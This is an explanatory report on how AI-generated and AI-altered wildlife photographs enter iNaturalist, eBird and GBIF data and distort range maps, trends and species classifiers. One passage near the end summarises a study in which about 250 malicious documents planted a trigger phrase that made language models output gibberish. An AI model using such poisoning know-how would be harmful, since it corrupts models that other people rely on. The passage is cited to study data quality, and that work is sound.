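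In the mailing-list discussion *research grade*, Russo (2018) asked iNaturalist to require two people to agree with the first species name. Scott Loarie, then iNaturalist's co-director, replied that moving the threshold would only trade one kind of error for another. He preferred a model that estimates each identifier's skill and each record's risk of error together. Agreement from skilled identifiers lowers a record's estimated risk, and identifiers who often support the right name get a higher skill estimate. iNaturalist could then accept some records sooner and hold others back for longer.

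iSpot, another website for identifying wildlife, did use weighted votes. According to users in *Implement an iSpot style reputation system*, a recognised expert's identification could count 1,000 times as much as a beginner's. A former user who had helped run it in southern Africa said that the system failed there until curators appointed experts from outside, because few users knew enough to agree with the experts and so raise their scores. The same person described one way to game such a system: users who trusted an expert could agree with everything the expert named, which would raise the expert's score without any independent check.

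Opponents in the same discussion feared that scores would encourage cliques and make beginners feel worthless. One beginner said they would stop identifying, which would be a loss when identifiers are already scarce. iNaturalist initially worried that scores might turn identification into a game or confuse users. A user in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* reports that iNaturalist has opposed trust scores more than once. A moderator closed the iSpot discussion by saying that any future system would use people's activity on iNaturalist, not outside qualifications.

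These scores are also a weak defense against generated images because they measure how well someone identifies organisms, not whether they are honest about where they have been. An agent could earn hundreds of wins by correctly identifying common birds, then use that reputation to get a fake accepted. If the score were public, the forger could also see when an account was trusted enough to use.

A private score would still be useful for sorting a queue, as long as no score exempted an account from checks. *Blog Post Discussion* includes a simpler proposal for researchers, which is to label each research-grade record low, medium or high certainty by how many people agreed. This wouldn't require extra identifications, whereas raising the threshold to three would leave many species without enough identifiers to reach research grade. But the label would describe confidence in the name, so it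 shouldn't imply that anyone had checked the photograph.

### Measuring how many fakes there are

A random sample of images could show how common fakes are, which flags can't. If a share *p* of all images is fake and experts recognise every fake, the chance that they find none in *n* random images is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest share of fakes still reasonably compatible with finding none. When *p* is small, this bound is about 3/*n*.

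Experts will miss some fakes. If they catch only a share *s*, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 images are fake when experts catch 70%, they would have to examine about 43,000 images and find no fakes:

3 / (0.7 × 0.0001) ≈ 43,000

At three minutes an image, that is about 2,150 hours of work. iNaturalist organised a similar effort for its March 2024 accuracy experiment, which had more than 2,750 validators, and it asked some of them to review up to 100 observations. If 2,750 people took part again, each would need to examine about 16 images, which would take less than an hour. They would need different skills, since correctly identifying a moth three times doesn't show that someone can recognise an AI-generated image of one.

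Even if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the experts would have only about a 74% chance of finding no fakes. If they found one, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6 in 10,000, and they would need a larger sample to support the original claim. The formula also assumes that they never mistake a real photograph for a fake, so they would have to investigate any suspicious image before counting it.

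iNaturalist could learn more by sampling some groups separately, such as new accounts, contest entries and first records of a species in a country. It would then have to weight each group by its share of all images to estimate the overall rate. Sampling several pictures from one account adds less information than the same number from different accounts, because a forger's uploads tend to be fake together.

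The weakest part of the calculation is *s*, the share of fakes that experts catch. If experts caught only 30%, finding none in 43,000 images would rule out rates above 2.3 in 10,000, not 1 in 10,000. Experts can't measure *s* from the sample because they don't know which fakes they missed, so someone has to test them on images whose origin is already known.

This is the best argument for the supervised test with planted fakes that a user proposed in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*. If identifiers caught 140 of 200 test fakes, the estimate of *s* would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That estimate would apply only to similar images checked in a similar way. Volunteers working quickly through an identification queue would probably catch fewer fakes than experts who had been asked to look for them, so iNaturalist should test the two groups separately.

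Seeding fakes deceives volunteers and takes time they meant to give to real wildlife. Two people spending 30 seconds on each of 200 test images would use only about three hours and 20 minutes in total. The loss of trust could be more serious, especially among identifiers still tired from cleaning up contest records. Another participant in the discussion supported the idea but thought it might be hard to coordinate.

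Planting false records without a platform's consent can go wrong, as it did in the eBird audit. iNaturalist could instead ask identifiers to opt in, tell them that test images may appear during the year, and show the images only to them on the identification page. The fakes would never enter the public database, so nobody could download them as data. An outside ethics board should approve the plan first, and iNaturalist should report only group results, so that no volunteer becomes known for missing a fake. People who opt in may be more alert than usual, which would make the measured catch rate somewhat too high.

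## How false records reach research databases and distort results

When iNaturalist users flag a generated image, the record becomes "casual" and drops out of the weekly export to GBIF, so later downloads don't include it. Scientists who have already downloaded the record still have it and must find out about the change for themselves.

### What GBIF receives

iNaturalist sends GBIF only research-grade records, so an AI flag or a failed evidence vote removes the record from GBIF rather than adding a warning to it. This is enough when users agree that a photograph is fake. But if one identifier votes that it has been altered and two others disagree, the record can stay research grade, and a scientist would have to open the original iNaturalist page to see the disagreement.

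Some iNaturalist records also include DNA sequences. iNaturalist warns that these get no quality control, and that users can't check on the site whether a sequence resembles others from the same species. A forger could add a published sequence to a record with a generated photograph, and the sequence and photograph would look like independent evidence.

eBird sends GBIF much less. According to eBird, GBIF gets a new file once a year with basic details such as species, date and location, but nothing about how long or how far the observer searched. Suomen Lajitietokeskus, Finland's biodiversity data centre, adds that the observers' names are anonymised. A GBIF user therefore can't check the observer's other records for signs of forgery.

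The "Artificial" tag applies to a picture, so the sighting can stay in the data after a curator hides the picture. eBird says its tags change how media are used in "scientific output", but doesn't specify whether the sighting itself gets a warning. If the sighting gets no warning, an invented cardinal sighting in Vermont could reach GBIF without the generated picture or the tag marking it as artificial.

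Researchers worried about false records are better off getting eBird's data directly rather than through GBIF. eBird's main dataset comes out every month, while the GBIF file comes out once a year, so a correction made just after the GBIF release could take almost a year to appear there. The main dataset also includes the observer's effort, and researchers who get the data directly can choose whether to include flagged records that reviewers haven't yet decided on.

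### Copies that outlast a correction

In *Observations of cultivated plants on GBIF*, an iNaturalist forum discussion, a GBIF employee said that GBIF imports the full iNaturalist dataset every seven days. A record that has lost research grade should therefore soon disappear from GBIF's website, but other portals keep their own copies. In May 2026, Croatia's biodiversity portal had a version of the iNaturalist data that was less than two weeks old, but its entry for the eBird dataset gave November 2024 as the last check for new data.

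GBIF also makes copies that are supposed to stay unchanged. GBIF's *Occurrence snapshots* describes full monthly exports, some of which go to Microsoft, Amazon and Google's cloud services. Each export has a DOI, a permanent identifier that scientists can cite. Unchanged copies help scientists repeat an analysis, but a fake that was in GBIF on the day of a snapshot stays in that snapshot.

Ordinary downloads may not last as long. Under a rule it announced in 2018, GBIF marks each new download file for deletion after six months, unless the user asks for longer or cites the file in research. It keeps the search terms and the list of datasets permanently. For one deleted file from January 2021, GBIF offers to rerun the search on current data. But a user in *Version control of a dataset*, a discussion on GBIF's forum, points out that the new results will probably differ.

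Suppose someone exposes a fake record after a range study has used GBIF data. If the study cited its download, GBIF should still have the file, and anyone can check whether the fake was in it. If the study didn't cite its download, a new search will return the corrected data, and only the researchers' own copy can show what they used.

Checking an old download for withdrawn records is awkward. In *Determining if Occurrences Have Been Deleted*, another GBIF forum discussion, a user described looking up 100,000 records that had vanished from a repeated search. GBIF still had 44,765 of them, which had presumably stopped matching the search terms. The other 55,235 were gone, each leaving only a "tombstone" page. Some records also reappear under a new number, so a missing number doesn't prove that anyone withdrew the record.

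Even a real deletion may have nothing to do with AI, since the contributor may have closed an account or changed a licence, or identifiers may have corrected the name. iNaturalist could publish a list of records withdrawn because of AI flags or evidence votes. Scientists could then quickly check their old downloads against it.

### Fields for generated and altered media

GBIF's data follow Darwin Core, a shared set of field names such as species, date and coordinates. Darwin Core can link a record to its photographs and has fields for free-text remarks, but it appears to have no dedicated field for marking media as generated or altered.

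A companion standard, Audiovisual Core, describes the photographs and recordings themselves. The *Audiovisual Core List of Terms* (2026), published by TDWG, which maintains both standards, has no field for AI-made media either. The closest field is "Resource Creation Technique", which covers retouching. TDWG considers it especially important to note edits that a viewer wouldn't notice, such as removing a distracting twig. If nobody knows the details, it suggests a general warning that the media "may have been manipulated to improve appearance".

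This field could hold a warning about the sparrow with the false stripe. But it is optional free text, so one platform might write "AI enhanced" and another "edited in Gemini", and a scientist couldn't reliably filter out both. Another optional field, "Derived From", could link an edited picture to its original, which for the altered oriole would have been more useful than any description of the software.

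The news industry already has standard labels for AI-generated media. IPTC recommends that AI generators mark their output as "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" in a field called Digital Source Type, and it has another label for composites with synthetic elements. Audiovisual Core already includes several of IPTC's location fields, so it could add Digital Source Type too.

TDWG's *Image Quality and AI-Readiness (IQAIR)* sets out a task group's three-year plan to review and propose metadata terms for image quality, provenance and suitability for machine learning. The plan doesn't mention generated images, but they would fit naturally under provenance. Somebody will have to fill in any new field, so it will work best for edits that contributors admit to or curators have already found.

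### Why rare species suffer most

Suppose a study covers 1,000 sites. A species has a 60% chance of being recorded at each site where it lives, and a 1% chance of being falsely recorded at each site where it doesn't, through a wrong name, a wrong location or a fake picture.

If the species lives at 100 sites, observers will correctly record it at about 60 of them. The other 900 sites will produce about 9 false records, so 9 of the 69 sites on the map, or 13%, will be wrong. If it lives at only 10 sites, the map will show about 6 correct sites and 10 false ones.

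| Sites where the species lives | Correct sites on the map | False sites on the map | Share of the map that is false |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 60 | 9 | 13% |
| 10 | 6 | 9.9 | 62% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The number of correct sites changes from case to case, but the number of false sites stays almost the same because nearly all the sites are empty in every case.

The same errors distort trends. If the species declines by 90%, from 100 sites to 10, the number of sites on the map falls by only 77%, from 69 to 16. If it then dies out, it still appears at 10 sites. False records can also make a stable species seem to be spreading. If the species stays at 10 sites while the chance of a false record doubles to 2%, the number on the map rises from 16 to 26.

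The 1% is an assumption that covers every kind of error, and generated images alone are probably much rarer. But a single false record can distort the data for a species that nobody has recorded in a country before. If nobody had caught the false record of a Red-winged Blackbird in Brazil, an altered picture of an oriole would have been the country's only record of the species. Researchers often discard isolated points like this one, but that would also remove genuine first records of species arriving somewhere new.

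### Models that allow for false records

Ecologists often use occupancy models to estimate where a species lives when observers sometimes miss it. These models require repeated visits to each site. If observers find a frog on some visits to a pond but not on others, the model can estimate how often they overlook it, and from that, how many ponds with no frog records actually have frogs.

The basic model assumes that every record is correct, so it treats a site with even one record as certainly occupied. More visits can therefore make the map less accurate. With ten visits to each site and a 1% chance of a false record on each visit, about 9.6% of the empty sites will get at least one false record. A species that lives at 10 of 1,000 sites would appear to live at about 105.

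A false-positive occupancy model adds a probability for such errors. It estimates three quantities:

- *ψ*, the probability that the species lives at a site
- *p*, the probability that a visit produces a record if the species lives there
- *f*, the probability that a visit produces a record if it doesn't

For a site with *n* visits, the probability of a particular sequence with *y* records is:

*ψ* × *p*^*y* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *y*) + (1 − *ψ*) × *f*^*y* × (1 − *f*)^(*n* − *y*)

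The part before the plus sign covers the case where the species lives at the site, and the part after it covers the case where every record there is false. Fitting the model means finding the values of *ψ*, *p* and *f* that best explain the records from all the sites.

With *ψ* at 1%, *p* at 60% and *f* at 1%, a site with one visit and one record has only a 38% chance of being occupied. If two visits both produce records, the chance rises to 97%, because two independent errors at one site are very unlikely. But if one person uploaded two generated pictures from the same pond, the errors aren't independent, and 97% is far too high.

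True and false records are also hard to tell apart with this model. It would fit the same data equally well if the species lived at 99% of sites, observers recorded it on 1% of visits there, and 60% of visits to empty sites produced a false record. Researchers can rule this out by assuming that *p* is larger than *f*. It is harder to rule out the more realistic possibility that the species does live at the sites with occasional records but is difficult to find there.

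Extra data can solve this problem. Researchers select records they consider certain, such as those with a clear photograph, and the model treats any site with a certain record as occupied. It can then estimate the error rate among the uncertain records by comparing them with the certain ones.

A convincing fake photograph undermines this method because it goes into the confirmed subset. Suppose the species lives at 10 of the 1,000 sites and half of its true records have a clear photograph, which gives 3 confirmed sites. If 1 in 1,000 empty sites has a convincing fake, that adds about one false site, so a quarter of the confirmed sites are false. For a species at 100 sites, about 3% would be false. The model would also underestimate *f* because it counts the fakes as true records.

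The confirmed subset should therefore include evidence that didn't come from an uploaded picture, such as a surveyor's visit, a specimen, or a recording from equipment the researchers control. This is most practical for rare species, which also need it most. A team could visit all 16 recorded sites of the species in the first example. If each visit to a site where the species lives has a 60% chance of finding it, three visits per site would miss it at only about 6% of those sites. Repeat visits work better for a plant or a pond-dwelling newt than for a migrating bird, which may have left before anyone arrives.

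These models also need data on when people looked for a species and didn't find it. eBird's own dataset has this information, because observers can submit complete checklists and report their effort. The yearly GBIF version leaves out effort, and an ordinary iNaturalist record doesn't show what the observer failed to find. A scientist who uses only GBIF's copies will find it hard to correct for false records with these models.

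### Effects on published research

No generated image is known to have distorted a published range map, population trend or other scientific result. Anderson and Lees, who have both studied the problem, told Ryan in 2026 that they expected or feared such a case in the future. A distorted map could go unnoticed, however, because people who make range maps rarely open the photographs.

The closest published case involves a doubtful photograph, though nobody has shown that it was AI-generated. In *Revisiting the debate*, Campos, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) describe a photograph of an apparent goblin shark, a rare deep-sea species, on a Greek beach. A member of the public took the photograph in 2020, and it later appeared on social media. In 2022, a scientific survey of new Mediterranean records included the shark, with the photograph as the only evidence.

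Specialists noticed that the number of gill slits, the body proportions and the missing teeth didn't fit a goblin shark. The scientists who had reported the shark replied that it was an embryo 17 to 20 cm long, then retracted both the record and their reply. The record was corrected because a goblin shark in the Mediterranean attracts a lot of attention, but a doubtful photograph of a small brown beetle might have stayed in the survey.

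Campos and colleagues also asked 621 people to rate nine AI-generated pictures of animals. Six got an average score of about 4 out of 5, which meant "real but highly modified". For an invented striped leopard, supposedly photographed by an automatic camera, 82% chose the highest score and only 3% called it completely false. The survey included no genuine photographs, so it can't show whether people could tell real pictures from generated ones. But the results suggest that a journal shouldn't accept a new species record just because a picture looks real to most people. Campos and colleagues recommend asking for the original file, the date and precise coordinates.

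Nobody appears to have measured how far generated images would shift a range map or trend. The closest figures come from other kinds of error. In Cochabamba, the number of verifiable species from the 2025 City Nature Challenge fell by 65% after volunteers checked the records. Anyone who used the original total would have greatly overestimated the number of wild species in the city.

AI can also distort results by misnaming real animals. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 research-grade iNaturalist photographs of vertebrate species found in Colombia. For species with few photographs online (the 10th percentile), the predicted accuracy was 6–12% in most groups and 41% for mammals. The model had to name a species every time, so letting it answer "unsure" should reduce the number of wrong names.

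The study began after a Colombian conservation group used ChatGPT to sort pictures from automatic cameras, and it identified one small mammal as a species whose known range ends in Panama. Paez Salamanca warns that such mistakes can also label a threatened species as a common one, which makes a site look less valuable than it is. These errors can happen with real, unedited photographs. For now, wrong names from chatbots may well do more damage to the data than generated pictures, though nobody has compared the two.

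### Enforcement and environmental assessment

A fake observation record matters much more when authorities use it as proof than when they use it as a tip. *Challenges in Using AI-Based Citizen-Generated Plant Observations as Forensic Evidence* mostly describes the use of records as tips. Automated identification can help customs officers choose which luggage to inspect for protected orchids, and a cluster of volunteers' records can alert an agency to an invasive plant. Somebody then looks at the real plant, so a fake record would waste an inspector's time but shouldn't lead to a penalty by itself.

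The paper sets further conditions for records that authorities use as evidence. The platform should store which version of an AI model suggested the name, the model's confidence score, and whether a classifier, a volunteer or an expert made each identification. This information would help a court judge how reliable the name is. It wouldn't show that the plant was growing at the recorded location, so investigators would still need to question the photographer or visit the site.

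Environmental assessments are more exposed because they often depend on records from a wide area. *Nine changes needed to deliver a radical transformation in biodiversity measurement* suggests that someone might fabricate data to make a threatened species near a project look more common than it is, or to make earlier projects look harmless. These motives are realistic, but the paper also calls fabricated data an "existential crisis" for AI data analysis and evidence synthesis (combining results from many studies), which is too strong while nobody has found a distorted result.

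Suppose a newt species lives in 10 ponds and a housing project would destroy two of them, or 20%. If someone adds fake records from 15 other ponds, the loss appears to be only 8%. A surveyor who visits the building site will confirm that the records there are correct, but won't discover that the other 15 ponds have no newts. Before an authority accepts that a species is common elsewhere, it should send someone to check a sample of those other places.

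## Training and testing AI models on crowd-sourced records

A scientist who learns that a record is false can delete it from a range map in seconds. It is harder to correct a species classifier already trained on its photograph, because someone has to retrain the model without the photograph, and people who don't update their apps will keep using the old version.

### How photographs get into the models

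A species needs at least 100 photographs and 60 observations before iNaturalist adds it to the classifier, according to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?* The platform uses at most five photographs from each observation. Observations don't have to be research grade, but iNaturalist gives priority to those whose names the community supports. It tests the classifier on other photographs, which must have a community identification.

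This priority makes wrong names less likely. It may also favour generated images, which can be quicker to confirm than blurry genuine photographs.

A flag affects the classifier only after another round of training. On 7 January 2026, loarie announced a version trained on data that iNaturalist had exported on 16 November 2025. If users flagged an AI-generated image of a mantis in early December, that version could still have learned from it, although the site no longer displayed the image. iNaturalist retrains every month or two, and the next version should leave the image out because the flag replaces the file with a placeholder. An AI-altered photograph that users have voted down may remain in the training data, because the file stays on the site and iNaturalist's published rule doesn't exclude casual records from training.

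Old versions of a model also stay in use. According to iNaturalist, its simpler identification app, Seek, had only just moved from version 2.17 to 2.20 in January 2026, while the main site was on 2.27. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* gives September 2024 as the export date for version 2.16, the one before 2.17, so Seek had probably been relying on data more than a year old.

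The Cornell Lab trains Merlin's photo and sound identification on the Macaulay Library. eBird doesn't mention training in its policy on the "Artificial" and "Over-edited" tags. The Cornell Lab could easily leave out everything tagged "Artificial", and probably does. Deciding whether to leave out "Over-edited" media is harder. The photo of a Black-chested Mountain Tanager with invented feather detail still shows that species, and for a rare bird, such a photo might be one of very few.

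The delay can be longer for the British platform iRecord. A corrected name reaches the Naturalis classifier only at the next annual training, according to Skinner and Hutchinson.

Research datasets are usually fixed once released. In 2021, Van Horn and colleagues published iNat2021, a standard test for species classifiers with about 2.7 million training photographs of 10,000 species from iNaturalist. Nobody can remove a photograph from the copies that researchers have already downloaded. But the photographs are older than the tools that can generate a convincing picture of a named species, so iNat2021 should contain almost no generated images.

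Newer datasets don't have that protection, and some include records that the community hasn't confirmed. *DivShift* (Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) used about 7.3 million plant images from 3.9 million iNaturalist records along the west coast of North America, including records that still needed identification as well as research-grade ones. City Nature Challenge records made up less than 6% of the observations but included more than half of the species. Contest records are therefore attractive to anyone who wants a varied dataset, but the 2025 event in Cochabamba shows how much checking they can need.

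Some datasets also contain other datasets. Stevens and colleagues (2024) combined iNat2021 with two other collections to make TreeOfLife-10M, which has about 10 million images. They used it to train BioCLIP, a model that matches pictures with species names and their place in the biological classification. Gu and colleagues released its successor, BioCLIP 2, in 2025 after training it on more than 200 million images, most of them from GBIF. Any iNaturalist picture that users had flagged before the team collected its GBIF data should be absent from the dataset. If users flag a picture now, someone has to find it in the dataset, publish a corrected version and retrain the model. Anyone who has built a classifier on top of BioCLIP 2 then has to retrain that too.

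### Ten pictures of a rare species

iNaturalist's *New computer vision model*, a post about the 2021 release, put the number of training photographs at nearly 21 million. Ten generated images would have been about one in 2.1 million. But if they all showed a species that had just reached 100 photographs, they would be a tenth of its examples. Because of the five-photograph limit, a forger would need only two records to supply them.

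Those ten pictures could also bring the species into the classifier early, since the 90 genuine photographs alone would not have been enough. The app can then suggest the species to other contributors, and some of them will accept the suggestion.

Many research datasets limit the number of photographs per species, which protects common species much more than rare ones. Suppose a common moth has 100,000 photographs, ten of them AI-generated, and a dataset includes 300 chosen at random. The chance that it includes even one AI-generated photograph is about 3%. If a rare moth has 100 photographs, ten of them AI-generated, the dataset includes all 100 because they fall under the limit.

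The small version of iNat2021 used 50 photographs of each species. If a builder chose 50 at random from the rare moth's 100, about five would be fake. The share of fakes would still be about a tenth, but the classifier would have only about 45 genuine photographs from which to learn how much the moth varies.

Some birds have far fewer photographs than that. All About Birds' *Macaulay Library's Best Bird Photos 2025* includes one of the archive's only eight images of the Taliabu Bush Warbler, a bird from an Indonesian island. Adding two fakes would make a fifth of the warbler's pictures fake, and a curator would have few genuine photos to compare them with.

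### Scattered mistakes and repeated ones

The damage from faulty pictures depends on what is wrong with them as well as how many there are. Classifiers can tolerate many random labelling mistakes if they also have plenty of correct examples. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits with more than 90% accuracy, even after adding 100 randomly labelled pictures for every correctly labelled one. Random mistakes are spread across the possible labels, so they partly cancel out and the correct label remains the most common one for each digit.

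That result is only partly reassuring for rare species. The researchers found that a model needs more correct examples as the number of mistakes rises, and a species with only 90 genuine photographs may not have enough. Generated images can also repeat the same error. If a popular editing tool tends to add a dark stripe to sparrows, a classifier can't distinguish the stripe from a real feature of the species.

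Suppose Samsung phones really did add the stripes in the suspicious lizard photographs, and that they altered 100 of the 1,000 training photographs of a common plain species. Suppose also that a rare species with real stripes has 100 training photographs. Half of the training photographs showing striped lizards would then be labeled as the common species. A classifier that relied only on the stripes and followed those proportions would give a new photograph of the rare species a 50% chance of being the common one.

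Now suppose the common lizard has the same number of bad training examples, but these 100 photos are ordinary naming mistakes spread evenly over 20 other species. Only five of the photos show the rare striped lizard. The classifier would then train on 105 photos of striped lizards, five with the wrong name, and the chance of confusing the two species would be about 5%.

These figures are illustrative, and a real classifier would also use the lizard's shape and background. But they show why an overall error rate is a poor guide to the harm from generated images. A dataset builder can also check for unexpected markings that appear mainly in photographs from one phone model or editing program.

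### When generated pictures return as observations

Companies train image generators on huge collections of pictures from the web, which include volunteers' wildlife photographs. Someone can use a generator to make a picture of a mantis and upload it as a new observation. If nobody notices the fake, it can become training data for the next species classifier and the next image generator.

There is evidence for each step, but nobody seems to have traced a single picture through the whole cycle. Anderson documented AI-generated pictures of mantises on iNaturalist. In the edited oriole picture, Gemini gave a South American bird with relatively few photographs online the features of a heavily photographed North American one, and a generator might return similar pictures to the dataset. Such a picture does little harm to training if the contributor labels it "Red-winged Blackbird", because the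 dataset already has thousands of genuine blackbird photographs. If it is still labelled "Epaulet Oriole", it gives a classifier a false example of an oriole with red shoulders, and there are fewer genuine oriole photographs to offset the error.

The loop can also operate through names alone, even when the photograph is genuine. If nobody checks a name that the app suggested, iNaturalist can use it as a label to train the next version, so the classifier learns partly from its own earlier suggestions.

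In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on text that the first had written, and continued for several generations. The models first lost rare content and later produced repetitive nonsense, an effect the researchers called model collapse.

When generators are trained on other generators' pictures, rare content disappears first because a sample can miss it by chance. Suppose 1% of a butterfly's photographs show an unusual pale form, and a generator reproduces that proportion. If it makes 100 pictures, the chance that none shows the pale form is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, a second generator trained only on those pictures will have no examples of the pale form, and neither will any generator trained only on the second one's output.

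The loss depends on discarding the real photographs. Even in the 2024 experiments, keeping 10% of the original data greatly reduced the damage. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that performance kept getting worse when generated data replaced the old data at each generation, but not when it was added to the old data.

They also proved this for a simple statistical model. When each generation replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large. When the data accumulate, later generations add a quarter of the original error, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the original.

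Biodiversity platforms keep their old photographs, so the case in which new data is added to the old describes them better. A complete collapse of iNaturalist's classifier is very unlikely. But even with a limit on its average error, the classifier could still often misidentify species that had few genuine photographs to begin with.

Dohmatob and colleagues later analysed simplified models in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) and found that even a small, constant share of generated data can limit accuracy, so that adding more data eventually stops helping. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a model can avoid getting steadily worse and still be less accurate than it would have been with clean data.

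Souly and colleagues (2025) deliberately sabotaged language models and found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the number of malicious documents mattered more than their share of the training data. A contributor who brightens a sparrow photograph isn't trying to sabotage a model, and species classifiers are a different kind of model, so the result doesn't show how many bad photographs a platform can tolerate. It mainly shows that a tiny share of bad examples can't be assumed harmless, especially when they all teach the same association.

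No published experiment seems to measure this directly for species classifiers, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take species from iNat2021 with 100 photographs each, replace one, five or ten photographs per species with versions that a chatbot had "improved", and retrain the classifier each time. They could then test each classifier on the same unaltered photographs. A comparison group with the same number of random naming mistakes would show how much the shared pattern matters.

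### When synthetic images help

Generated pictures can be useful training data. In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (2020), Beery and colleagues tried to improve how well models identify animals that rarely appear in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They simulated extra pictures of animals, varying the poses and lighting. Training on these pictures considerably reduced errors for a rare class, and varied pictures helped most.

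The researchers knew which pictures were synthetic, used them only for training, and tested the classifier on real photographs. If the synthetic pictures had made the classifier worse, the researchers could have removed them. A platform that unknowingly accepts generated images cannot keep them out of test data or remove them if they make a classifier worse.

Synthetic pictures also can't supply information about anatomy that nobody has documented. A simulation can place a well-known deer in hundreds of new positions because the person who built it knows what a deer looks like from behind. An image generator trained on eight pictures of a warbler will produce an unreliable version of the underside of its tail if none of them show it. Synthetic images are therefore most useful for species that are rare in the dataset but familiar to specialists, who can check the results.

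### Fakes in the test set

Generated images cause a different problem when they are among the photographs that developers use to measure accuracy. iNaturalist tests each new classifier on 1,000 random research-grade records in each group of organisms, and it reported an average accuracy of 90.7% for version 2.16. Users have marked so few images as suspected AI that the overall average is probably reliable for now, even if users have missed most of the fakes.

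A rare bird species may have only ten test photographs. Suppose two are AI-generated, and the classifier correctly identifies four of the eight genuine ones, an accuracy of 50%. If both fakes are clear, typical pictures of the species, it will probably identify them correctly and score six out of ten, or 60%. If an AI tool has given both birds another species' markings, the classifier's answers for them will probably be counted as wrong and it will score four out of ten, or 40%, although its real ability is the same in both cases.

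For wholly generated images, inflated scores seem more likely, because test photographs need a community identification and clear, typical pictures are the easiest to identify. The inflation could be larger if the same generator made pictures in both the training and test sets, since a classifier could learn that generator's version of a moth and then get credit for recognising it again. According to a comment under iNaturalist's *A new computer vision model including 4,717 new taxa*, iNaturalist keeps the observations for training and testing separate. That prevents two photographs of one encounter from ending up in both sets, but one person could still have uploaded generated moths in several observations.

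Removing the fakes from a test set later can also make comparisons with published scores misleading. Suppose an old classifier identified 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, or 90%. Curators then remove 50 generated images, all of which it had identified correctly, so its score falls to 850 of 950, or 89.5%. A new classifier gets 853 of the 950 right, or 89.8%. It is slightly better than the old one, but anyone who compares its score with the published 90% will conclude that it is worse.

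Running both the old and new classifiers on the cleaned test set makes their scores comparable. iNaturalist already tests each new version alongside the previous one, so its comparisons are fair. Outside researchers often copy earlier scores from published papers, and they may not be able to get the old models.

Cleaning a dataset can change what a test measures. In *Bugs in Citizen-Science Data*, Gavrilov, Schouten and Manolache (2025) took volunteers' photographs of similar-looking plants and filtered out those that were poorly composed or included people or other species. They then tested existing biodiversity models on the filtered sets and found that image quality significantly affected reliability. However, a filter for tidy composition would probably let most generated images through. It would also remove some of the blurry but genuine photographs that a classifier must handle in ordinary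 use.

Errors can survive in a dataset for years. ImageNet-1k, which dates from 2010, has been one of the most widely used tests for image recognition. More than a quarter of its images show wild animals, but its makers consulted no wildlife experts. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 experts to check the 13,450 wild-animal images in its validation set, the part that researchers use to measure accuracy. They found that 12.3% had the wrong label, including 7% of the bird images and 27% of the reptile images. In five classes, more than 90% of the labels were wrong.

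In many of these mistakes, a picture labelled as a rare animal showed a common relative. Nearly all the pictures labelled as the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, showed pet ferrets, mostly indoors. The test therefore marked a classifier correct when it identified a pet as an endangered animal. About 1.4% of all the pictures, or roughly 190, showed stuffed toys and other artificial animals.

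None of this involved generative AI, and the original labellers were members of the public working from Google's image search, so the 12% isn't an estimate for iNaturalist. The delay in finding the errors is more relevant. A 2015 study suggested that at least 4% of the bird labels were wrong, but nobody checked all the wild animals until seven years later. By then, researchers had cited the dataset about 32,000 times. Specialists could also see most of these errors by looking at the images, but they won't be able to identify a good AI-generated image of a moth that way.

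### Pictures that never pass through a platform

Developers also train models on open-web pictures, which no identifier or reviewer has seen. One example is the collection of AI-drawn bird stickers, which its developer finished in less than a week. APPSO reported in November 2026 that the collection covered 11,011 species and 91 subspecies after a checklist update.

The developer used an AI model to score the pictures and set a pass mark of 80. If a bird's picture still failed after two more attempts, the developer kept the best version. The first public release included 3,388 pictures below the pass mark, about 31% of the total. The developer later rescored the whole collection using a different AI standard and announced that every picture had passed, but no ornithologist had systematically reviewed the collection.

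An error got through in the peregrine falcon sticker. The reference photograph was taken from below, and feathers and a branch hid the bird's feet. A script removed the branch, and the image model filled the gap with thin claws instead of a falcon's powerful ones. The AI reviewer didn't check the proportions of the feet. A birdwatcher noticed the mistake by comparing the sticker with real photographs, but most people wouldn't have.

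The developer calls the pictures illustrations and invites corrections, and their white borders make them easy to recognise. Nobody is known to have trained a species classifier on them. But each picture comes with a species name and the identifiers that eBird and GBIF use for that species, and other programs can load the collection with a single line of code. These features are useful for a birdwatching app, but they also make the collection look like a ready-made training set, with exactly one picture of each of thousands of species that have few photographs online.

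The developer eventually released the stickers under a licence that lets others reuse them with credit. The reference photographs had open licences for only 1,986 of the original 11,064 species, and the developer had recorded no licence for 2,017 species. Someone who filters a dataset by licence could therefore keep an AI-drawn sticker and discard the photograph it was based on.

A general label can also get lost when people copy individual pictures. In late October 2026, readers found an illustration of a two-headed shrimp in a Chinese series of marine biology books. According to the preface, AI tools had made most of the illustrations, but a person who saves one page, or a program that collects the picture from a website, may not get the preface with it. The publisher began recalling the books, but any copies of the pictures online would have to be removed separately.

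### What dataset builders can record and do

The simplest protection is to keep information that the platforms already have. The photograph's upload date is particularly valuable because it comes from the platform's server, whereas a contributor can falsify the capture date. A picture uploaded in 2019 can't have come from a generator released in 2025. Builders should use the photograph's upload date, not the record's, because people can add new pictures to old records.

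| Information to keep with each image | How a dataset builder could use it |
|---|---|
| Platform's record and photograph numbers | Find images that users later flag or withdraw |
| Upload date and claimed capture date | Select images older than convincing generators; look for suspicious dates |
| Anonymous code for the contributor | Keep one person's images out of both training and test sets |
| Content Credentials and watermark results | Find declared AI edits without relying on appearance |
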